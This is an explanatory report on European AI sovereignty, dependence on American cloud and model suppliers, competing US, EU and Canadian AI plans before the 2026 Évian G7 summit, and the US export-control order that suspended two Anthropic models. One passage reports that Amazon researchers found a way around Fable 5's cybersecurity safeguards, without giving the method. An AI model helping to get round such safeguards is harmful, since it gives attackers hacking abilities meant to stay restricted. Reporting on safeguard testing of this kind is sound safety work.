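# European AI sovereignty and the transatlantic rift at the 2026 Évian G7 summit

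## What AI sovereignty means and where Europe depends on American suppliers

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to decide for itself how people build, run and use artificial intelligence on its territory. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a package of laws and strategies to cut Europe's dependence on foreign technology. In *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that it was too risky for Europe to depend on others for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids. Days later the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to block its two strongest models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off every customer to be sure of complying, the German broadcaster DW reported. The G7 leaders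 then met at Évian, in France, divided over whether America's allies should keep relying on American AI or build their own. The dispute matters because much of European government and business already runs on American software in American-run data centres, where an order from the US government can take effect at once.

The G7 is an informal group of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part in its meetings. Each year one member holds the presidency and hosts the summit, and in 2026 it was France. The group has no founding treaty, permanent staff or court. Its leaders agree on political statements by consensus, and these are not legally binding, though they can still influence members' own policies. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*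 (2026), the policy paper that came with the June package, cites a G7 declaration of May 2026 on AI openness in support of the EU's plans for open source software. Companies must, however, obey an EU regulation once the European Parliament and the member states have adopted it, and an American export control order binds a company as soon as it takes effect.

### What the word covers

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) treat AI sovereignty as a spectrum in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report for the Brookings Institution in Washington. A country moves along it by becoming more able to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure, which doesn't require making everything at home. They conclude that almost no country could do so, because minerals, chips, cloud services and models come from different places, and a few firms or states control the hardest steps. The report recommends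 managing dependence rather than ending it. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all give money to Brookings, which states that donations did not influence the findings. One can accept the report's definition of sovereignty without accepting its recommendation.

The European Commission's definition is more demanding than the Brookings one. It defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while reducing its strategic dependencies, and it wants progress "towards a full European technology stack", though it says this does not mean isolation or protectionism. A government that could switch freely between three foreign suppliers would do well by the Brookings definition, but it would still need some suppliers of its own to meet the Commission's.

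In debate the word stands for at least four things, and a country can have one without the others.

- **Legal control of data** concerns whose courts and police can demand to see it. A hospital in Lyon may keep its records in a data centre near Paris, and an American warrant may still reach them if an American company runs the building.
- **Continuity of service** concerns whether anyone abroad can turn a system off. An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters users can download and run on their own machines, offers a good deal of continuity even if its developer is in California or Hangzhou.
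- **Ownership of suppliers** concerns who holds the company and its equipment. Under a 2024 partnership that Tanner and colleagues describe, the Emirati firm G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft runs the operations and the cloud services. The Emirates have ownership there and have ceded much of the control.
- **The ability to build frontier models**, the most capable models available at a given time, is the hardest of the four to acquire. According to the London think tank Chatham House, only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. The middle powers, countries such as France, Germany, Japan and Canada that have real technical strength but trail those two, mostly choose narrower fields.

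A policy can serve one of these aims without advancing another. The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), part of the June package, would grade cloud services by sovereignty. Its rules cover data, continuity and ownership, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. A service could therefore earn the top grade without offering a frontier model.

### The AI stack, layer by layer

Engineers describe AI as a stack, with chips at the bottom, followed by data centres and cloud services, then models, and finally the applications people use. Tanner and colleagues add further layers, including energy and critical minerals. For critical minerals, Europe depends mainly on China, which dominates processing and refining.

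They rate the EU's member states, taken together, as leaders in every layer except compute hardware, the chips that supply the processing power. The rating measures whether at least one member state is strong in a layer, so it doesn't show which suppliers European customers buy from.

American companies lead in chip design, Taiwan in advanced manufacturing, and South Korea in memory and packaging. The EU produces only around 10% of the world's semiconductors, according to the European Commission. It depends on the United States and East Asia for AI chips and many older types.

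Chips would take longer to replace than any other layer. The Commission proposes a European plant for chips of 3 nanometres and below, the class that includes AI chips. It thinks pilot production is possible between 2030 and 2033, and volume production would come later. The first European Chips Act drew about €80 billion in announced commitments, of which some €52 billion is now going into projects, but the EU's share of global chip output is still near a tenth. The Commission estimates that the industry needs another €120 billion.

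A foreign government could put pressure on Europe by refusing export licences for new chips. Chips already installed in Europe would keep working, so an embargo would stop growth first and hurt existing services only as equipment aged. Europe could retaliate by restricting exports of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, which gives the Netherlands control over a step in the supply chain that others cannot quickly replace.

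Decisions by governments other than Washington can also affect Europe's access to chips, including less advanced ones. When the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, the dispute that followed disrupted semiconductor supplies. According to the Commission, recent chip shortages have hit industries including car manufacturing and healthcare equipment.

**Data centres and cloud.** Cloud services are computing power and software that customers rent over the internet. The figures for this layer are good, and most come from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level since. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, and most of the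 growth went to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) now hold 70% of the market. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, hold 2% each.

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives the same figures, 29% and 15%, for EU providers' share of the EU market, and puts the three hyperscalers' share at over 70%. Synergy's figures for Europe include Britain, one of the two largest markets, so they only approximate the EU's. They also cover all rented infrastructure, of which AI is a fast-growing part.

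A customer with simple systems might switch away from these suppliers in months, but one that has built its software around a single provider's tools may need years. The market as a whole could not switch soon, because European providers would have to grow to more than five times their present size to absorb everything that the three American companies now sell in Europe. American providers also invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy, calls "an impossible hill to climb" for any challenger.

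The Commission aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. That would ease the EU's shortage of computing power but would not necessarily increase European ownership, because American companies are already among the biggest builders of data centres there.

A foreign government with authority over the provider at this layer can demand the customer's data and order the provider to stop serving someone. Neither takes long, because the provider already holds the data and controls the accounts.

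Tanner and colleagues write that frontier-scale AI models are trained in the United States and China, and that such training is emerging in other countries, including France and Britain. The EU's best-known model developer is the French company Mistral, which publishes open-weight models.

How quickly customers can replace an American model depends on what they will accept instead. A developer whose application uses a standard interface can often switch to another model within days, but then has to test everything again. A customer who insists on a European model as strong as the best American one has to wait for somebody to build it. That requires capital and compute (the processing power for training and running models), and the EU is short of both. Funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. The European Commission observes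 that promising AI companies increasingly relocate or sell to foreign owners as they grow.

The Commission plans "AI gigafactories", each with computing performance equal to at least 75,000 advanced AI chips, but it had not opened the call for tenders at the start of June 2026. The first gigafactories will almost certainly run on imported chips, given the dates for the European plant, so progress in AI models would deepen Europe's dependence on imported hardware for some years.

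When a company hosts a model on its own servers, its government can order it to cut off foreign users, as the order against Anthropic showed. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, governments cannot recall those copies and can only block the release of the next version.

**Applications.** This layer includes office software, email, databases and the programs that apply AI in settings such as banks and tax offices. The Commission says the EU spends €264 billion a year "mostly on US proprietary IT products and services", a figure from a 2025 study by the consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large French users of digital technology. The American part is smaller than that total, which also covers far more than AI.

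According to a broader estimate, which the Commission attributes to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, more than 80% of the digital technology that the EU uses comes from suppliers elsewhere, counting infrastructure and intellectual property as well as products and services. That figure includes Asian suppliers as well as American ones.

Tanner and colleagues nevertheless see the most room for national choice in applications, because a government can adapt them to its own language, laws and public services without owning a chip plant. European alternatives exist for many everyday tools, such as the file-sharing software made by the German company Nextcloud. But a European application that relies on an American model in an American cloud stops working if either becomes unavailable.

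### The legal levers

The American government can affect European users through the companies that supply them. Some of its powers give it access to data, and others let it deny a service.

The main worry about access is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018. According to Chatham House, it allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data stored at home or abroad. The test is whether the company controls the data. Investigators need a warrant or similar legal process, but they serve the demand on the provider, and the European customer may never hear of it.

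Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys. This works less well for AI, because a model usually has to process text unencrypted.

The European Commission argues that foreign laws of this kind may conflict with fundamental rights and data protection in the EU. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework covers transfers of personal data across the Atlantic, but in the Commission's view it does not reduce dependence on American providers. Moving to a Chinese cloud would not solve the problem, since China requires companies that store data within its jurisdiction to give the state access.

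The American government can deny service through sanctions and export controls. Sanctions bar American companies from providing services to people and organisations on a government list. Export controls apply to a technology rather than a particular customer, and require a company to get permission before the technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. For years the best-known cases in AI concerned chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the June order against Anthropic as the first known American order of its kind under these powers.

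European ownership protects against some of these powers better than others. A purely European cloud company with no American business is much harder to reach with an American warrant. But American export rules can still cover the company's chips, because those rules can apply to American technology held abroad. Denying a service doesn't require access to the data, so customers can lose the service even if their data stays private.

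### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

Europe had a similar case well before June 2026. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that an American company that serves a sanctioned person risks fines, and its staff risk up to twenty years in prison.

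Microsoft disputes part of this account. Its president, Brad Smith, told reporters that the company's actions did not amount to cutting off the court. In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court from February onwards, during the steps that ended in "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself.

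The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Associated Press wrote about one man's mailbox and Microsoft's denial concerns the institution. Microsoft confirmed the disconnection but did not say who carried it out. The lesson for European governments is fairly narrow. Sanctions on a named official led to the loss of a digital service in The Hague, while the rest of the organisation kept working.

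By December 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that this had slowed the prosecutor's office but not stopped its investigations. Thorne said sanctions on the whole court, which the Trump administration reportedly considered in September 2025, would "bring things to a halt". Nervous suppliers might also cut off more than the law requires, and the Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this.

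Replacing American suppliers takes time even for a single institution with an urgent reason to switch, as the court's experience shows. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company, but it was still working with Microsoft when Justice Info published its article. Its evidence systems also rely on American companies, including one in Chicago under a five-year contract from 2022.

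At a Business and Trade Committee hearing in February 2026, published as *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), British MPs asked Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, about the worry that Washington could cut off access to American technology. Milward argued that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that Washington has little reason to cut off an ally. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, replied that the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else". The order against Anthropic four months later supports Maynard's point, since it made no exception for allies.

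Milward also offered two safeguards. Microsoft promises to defend its government customers in American courts, which could help against an unlawful order but would do little against a lawful one. It also sells Azure Local, which can run some workloads for a limited time without a connection to Microsoft. That would give a customer time to move to an alternative, if it already had one.

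## The rival plans of the United States, the EU and Canada before the summit

Between 2 and 4 June 2026 the United States, the EU and Canada each published a plan for AI, less than two weeks before their leaders met at Évian. Scott (2026) treated the plans as competing visions in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, an analysis for the news site Tech Policy Press. In Scott's account, the United States wants other countries to use more American technology, while Canada and the EU are trying to use less. The official documents support this account in outline, but the American order of 2 June hardly concerns other countries, and Canada still expects hyperscalers to build much of its computing capacity.

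### The American order of 2 June

President Trump set out his plan in an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. Most of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns defending American computer systems. Trump gave agencies 30 days to put cyber defence first and told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, with AI companies taking part voluntarily. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

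The order's section on frontier models matters more to other countries. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, is to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump explained that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a frontier model.

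Scott was therefore right that the White House imposed no mandatory rules on developers. But the exclusion applies only to that section of the order. It did not change the government's export control powers, which officials used against Anthropic before the summit opened.

The scheme may also be more important than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. If developers take part, officials will know weeks before a release what a model can do and whether they might want to restrict it.

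The order does not mention allied governments, and it leaves open whether a foreign ministry or company could become a trusted partner. It requires federal agencies to help American hospitals, banks and utilities obtain security tools, in some cases including the covered models, but provides no such help to European ones.

### Selling the American stack

Washington's request to its allies is part of a separate, older programme. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to promote exports of the American AI stack, and the department launched the American AI Exports Program that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

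The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the working rules. Companies form a consortium that can supply every layer of an AI system: hardware and cloud, data pipelines, models, security and applications. If the Secretary of Commerce approves the package, American officials include it among the options they offer to foreign governments and businesses. The companies may also get introductions to foreign officials, quicker review of their export licence applications and referrals to federal lenders.

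The ownership rules decide how much room is left for an ally's own industry:

- American content should normally make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware.
- Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. For an open-weight model, an American company can meet this test by deploying and supporting it, so a package could be built around a French open-weight model.
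- In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the models, or most of the hardware, as a "National Champion Enterprise". It can do so only in a package for its home country.

Under the last rule, a French developer could provide a closed model in an American package for France but not in one for Germany. That would do little to help a European company trying to expand across the continent.

Scott wrote that American exports of this kind often receive public financing. But the Trade Administration refers companies to lenders that each apply their own standards, and approval of a package guarantees neither a loan nor an export licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their concern seems especially relevant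 to Europe, where three American companies already hold 70% of the cloud market without the programme's help.

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed at the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in the scheme, which it was by then calling the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack, which suits customers who want only one layer.

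### Washington's case

William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's lead in AI depends on its ability to export "our AI to allies around the world". In a statement that the agency released on 1 April, he also said that the next generation of global AI infrastructure should be "built on American technology, standards, and values". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI research, development, and innovation" when the department named the 33 consortia.

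Competition with China makes the programme urgent. One of its official aims is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Scott identifies the rivals as Chinese firms and the main targets as countries of the Global Majority, roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America. The reasoning is that these countries will buy AI from somebody, and whoever sells it will gain lasting influence over them.

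This argument is fairly strong for countries with no AI industry of their own. The United States and China control 90% of the world's computing power, according to Stanford figures cited in *'Making China the elephant in the room'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so a buyer who rejects one may well end up with the other. The argument is weaker for Canada, France and Germany, whose governments are trying to build AI themselves or buy it from one another. A European purchase from a Canadian company does not benefit China. Under the programme's rules, a package has a stronger claim to approval when the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a "country of concern", but in much of the G7 the competitor would be a local supplier.

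### The European and Canadian plans

The Commission's package of 3 June aimed to shift purchases towards European suppliers, which von der Leyen described as "making our own choices". Unlike Trump's order, the laws in the package were still proposals.

Canada followed on 4 June. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* covers far more than sovereignty, including child safety, training and health care, and one of its main goals is simply to get more businesses using AI: 60% of them by 2034, compared with 12% now. For domestic infrastructure the government will:

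- continue to spend more than C$2 billion that it had already committed to computing capacity;
- build a public supercomputer for researchers and smaller companies;
- add C$700 million to a fund that helps smaller companies pay for computing in Canada;
- set up a C$500 million fund that can take stakes in Canadian AI companies.

Canada's new national AI strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced, according to the Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The Canadian Press called the strategy "light on timelines and details" in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026).

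Prime Minister Mark Carney explained the motive for Canada's strategy in a speech published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*. He warned that AI, like payment systems and supply chains, "could be weaponised against us", and promised that Canadians would be "masters in our own house". The strategy calls for infrastructure that does not depend on platforms a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. The order against Anthropic, which came days later, was an example of the risk Carney had described.

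Carney's speech was stricter on foreign purchases than the written strategy. He said Canada would build at home first, then work with like-minded allies, and buy from abroad "only after exhausting these options". The strategy sets the same order but allows officials to buy existing products "when appropriate", which would make it much easier for a procurement officer to justify choosing an American cloud.

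The government's own numbers also suggest that Canada's independence would be modest. It cites an estimate that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and it expects hyperscalers to provide much of that. The Canadian-controlled projects it is negotiating would provide 0.85 gigawatts by then, about 15% of the estimate, and could eventually grow to 2.3 gigawatts. That might be enough for government work and sensitive industries, but most Canadian businesses would probably still run their AI on foreign-owned machines.

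Carney also said that Canada is one of only four countries with a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots. As stated, this can't be right, because *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) had already listed models that the governments of Japan, Singapore, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had backed and released. The written strategy makes the narrower claim that Canada is home to one of only a handful of frontier model companies. That company is Cohere, which is based in Toronto and sells language models to businesses and governments.

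Canada asks more of its allies than the United States does. It wants them to use common AI models, share infrastructure, pool capital and research, and agree on how to evaluate models. It also wants them to open their public procurement to one another's companies. The strategy lists partners in Europe, the Indo-Pacific and the Middle East, but not the United States.

### Where the plans collide and where they agree

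**Binding international rules.** Scott reported that the United States had made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken its industrial advantage, and expected any language on AI governance at Évian to be watered down. Scott recalled that such gatherings had produced fairly firm commitments on the risks of generative AI two years earlier. The June order does not address international rules, so the evidence for American opposition comes from Scott's reporting and from observers such as Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who told Osmonbekov that G7 pledges on a more inclusive approach to AI were unlikely to interest the United States.

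Carney wanted the summit to prioritize cloud and child safety standards. Such standards fall well short of a treaty, and G7 statements are not binding. The EU's domestic laws cause sharper conflict because American companies must obey them to sell in Europe, whether or not Washington agrees.

The plans conflict most directly over how much American technology governments should buy. American diplomats will be offering complete American packages to governments that have just announced plans to reduce their dependence. A ministry could accept one layer and refuse the others, for instance by buying American chips and running them in a data centre that a local company owns. The later phase of the exports programme allows such partial sales, which leaves some room for compromise.

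Under Trump's order, American officials and developers together choose who gets early access to advanced models. The Canadian government wants essential systems to use technology that no foreign government can withdraw. The two plans conflict if essential Canadian systems rely on an American model that runs on its developer's servers.

The United States has since tightened control over access to chips too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which the Commerce Department considers more likely than most countries to let chips be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian data centre company therefore needs American permission to import chips that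 an American competitor in Brazil may be able to import without it.

Despite the rift, the three governments agree on several points. All treat AI as a matter of national security, and none proposes to replace American technology with Chinese technology. Canada will "continue to welcome" investment by hyperscalers where it benefits Canadians, and the Commission says it does not want isolation. The governments are also borrowing each other's methods. Canada's defends taking stakes in technology companies by pointing to France, Japan "and now the United States".

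The plans also overlap on open-weight models. Canada and the EU support open-source AI to avoid being locked in to one supplier, and the American programme accepts open-weight models from allied countries as long as an American company supports them.

### Alliances without the United States

The Canadian and German governments had begun working together before the June plans. They announced a digital alliance in December 2025, and on 14 February 2026 their digital ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists the declaration's subjects as secure computing infrastructure, research, commercialisation and training. Global News linked the agreement to Ottawa's push for stronger ties with countries other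 than the United States.

The ministers also launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance and want other trusted partners to join, but they announced no budget for it. Finland agreed in April to explore joining, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026). In June, Canada and Germany extended their cooperation to chip supply chains, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains* (2026).

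On 24 April, Cohere announced the largest business deal between the two countries' AI industries, a combination with Heidelberg-based Aleph Alpha. Scott writes that the alliance led to this acquisition, but the official record does not establish that, and neither company appears in the February announcement. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, both governments backed the deal once it was public, and Aleph Alpha's contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere.

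Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) presents the deal as an alliance of two sovereign AI providers, but the shareholdings look more like a takeover. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Germans had once seen Aleph Alpha as their answer to OpenAI, but it had given up developing large language models and turned to specialised business applications.

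The Schwarz Group, the German retail company that owns Lidl and more than a fifth of Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million to the venture, and its cloud service, STACKIT, is to host Cohere's systems. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) presented the deal as a counterweight to the United States and China. That description may overstate the deal's significance, since American cloud providers invest €500 million in Europe roughly every five days.

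Cohere has since sought much more funding. The research firm Sacra reports that on 29 October the company announced the first part of a round of up to C$7 billion, without disclosing how much it had secured. The Schwarz Group led the round, and the Canadian government was among the new investors. The American chipmaker Nvidia, already a shareholder, invested again, which suggests that it is hard to build a large AI company without American involvement.

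The EU made agreements of its own in the week before the summit. On 10 June it announced closer collaboration on AI with South Korea, and on 11 June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, signed a digital partnership in Brazil. Virkkunen said Brazil shares the EU's values and "is committed to open markets, to secure technologies".

South Korea is probably the more useful partner for reducing dependence, because its companies lead in memory chips, which every AI data centre needs. Brazil offers a large market and a like-minded government, but it cannot supply the hardware Europe lacks, and its companies have needed American licences for advanced chips since November.

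### Differences inside Europe

European governments have disagreed since before the June package about what a sovereign AI industry should look like. According to Chavez, the French government supported Mistral's 2023 funding round and the German government supported Aleph Alpha's. Three years later, Mistral is still France's candidate for a European champion, while Aleph Alpha is set to become part of a Canadian company.

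France supports Mistral while openly courting American firms. President Emmanuel Macron personally invited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to Évian, and Altman was one of eleven AI chief executives expected there. Scott reads the invitation as part of an effort to present France as Europe's leading AI country. The two policies are consistent if France wants investment and expertise within its borders, whoever owns them, but less so if it wants to reduce Europe's reliance on American suppliers.

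Macron was also looking for leverage over Washington. Before the summit he held a call with Chinese President Xi Jinping. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Osmonbekov that Macron wanted to show the Trump administration that France had other countries to work with. The tactic is risky for Europe, which depends on China for critical minerals about as heavily as it depends on the United States for AI models. Pearl thought losing either would be "pretty catastrophic".

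Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, reported that critics elsewhere in the EU consider a single national champion, France's Mistral, a weak basis for a European strategy. The issue is also commercial, because German or Dutch taxpayers who help to fund Mistral are helping a French company.

Germany has been more willing to give up national ownership in exchange for scale. By backing the Cohere deal, the German government accepted that a non-EU company would control the country's best-known model developer. In return, a German company will host the systems, and German public bodies will deal with a supplier from a friendly country. Wildberger described the wider partnership with Canada as "strengthening our technological sovereignty". That description is fair under the Brookings definition, which rests on the ability to make independent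 decisions, but someone who thinks sovereignty requires European ownership would have to call the deal a loss.

In late 2023, during negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Italy joined France and Germany in arguing that regulation without innovation could badly damage a country's prospects in AI. Italy has since put more public money into infrastructure than into a national champion. Developers used Leonardo, a supercomputer that the Italian government and the EU helped fund, to train Modello Italia, an open model based mainly on Italian text.

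The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so the Commission's proposals would not bind British ministries, but they could affect British companies that sell cloud services in the EU. The UK cooperates with Canada on AI safety, technical standards and defence, according to the Canadian strategy, while Germany cooperates with Canada mainly on industry and infrastructure.

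## How the United States cut off and restored access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on frontier models, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The model that had been open to the general public did not return until 1 July.

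### The release and the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test those filters before the launch.

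At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June in Washington, or 11:21 pm in Paris, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic would have to apply for a licence before giving any foreigner access, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

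Bove (2026), citing Politico in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company had resisted. The reported deadline was 90 minutes, a figure that Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, takes from press accounts and calls an ultimatum. Anthropic doesn't mention the deadline in its statements, but it confirms that the order took effect immediately. Shortly after midnight in Washington, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were off, so the shutdown took about seven hours at most.

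Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest one it had offered to the public before Fable 5.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use it to gain abilities Anthropic had reserved for Mythos users. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly defended the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). InfoQ (2026) reported that Sacks also wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

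Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process for doing so.

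Anthropic's view has some support inside the government. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

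The two statements can both be true, since strong safeguards may still have one gap that worries officials. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the evaluation. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked for it on 18 June, in a letter published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether their developers would receive similar orders.

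Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". Some American commentators therefore saw the June order as punishment. The motive made little practical difference to European customers. Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, described them as collateral damage in a dispute between the American government and an American company.

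### How an export control reaches a hosted model

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A hosted model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on the developer's servers, and only users' questions and the model's answers cross the border. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

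Lutnick's order took the form of an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, BIS can tell a single company in private that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the requirement applies at once. The agency had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

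- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- The department's own regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco can therefore count as sending it to France. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents.

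The disputed step is treating use of a model as a "release" of its technology. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control. The weights are the easiest to justify treating as controlled technology, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's staff. The government could also argue that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled information. That would justify blocking those answers, but not ordinary requests from foreigners, such as help with a spreadsheet. A ban on all foreign access would be the broadest control and has the least support in the existing rules.

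BIS itself had taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the agency's powers to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had those powers. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

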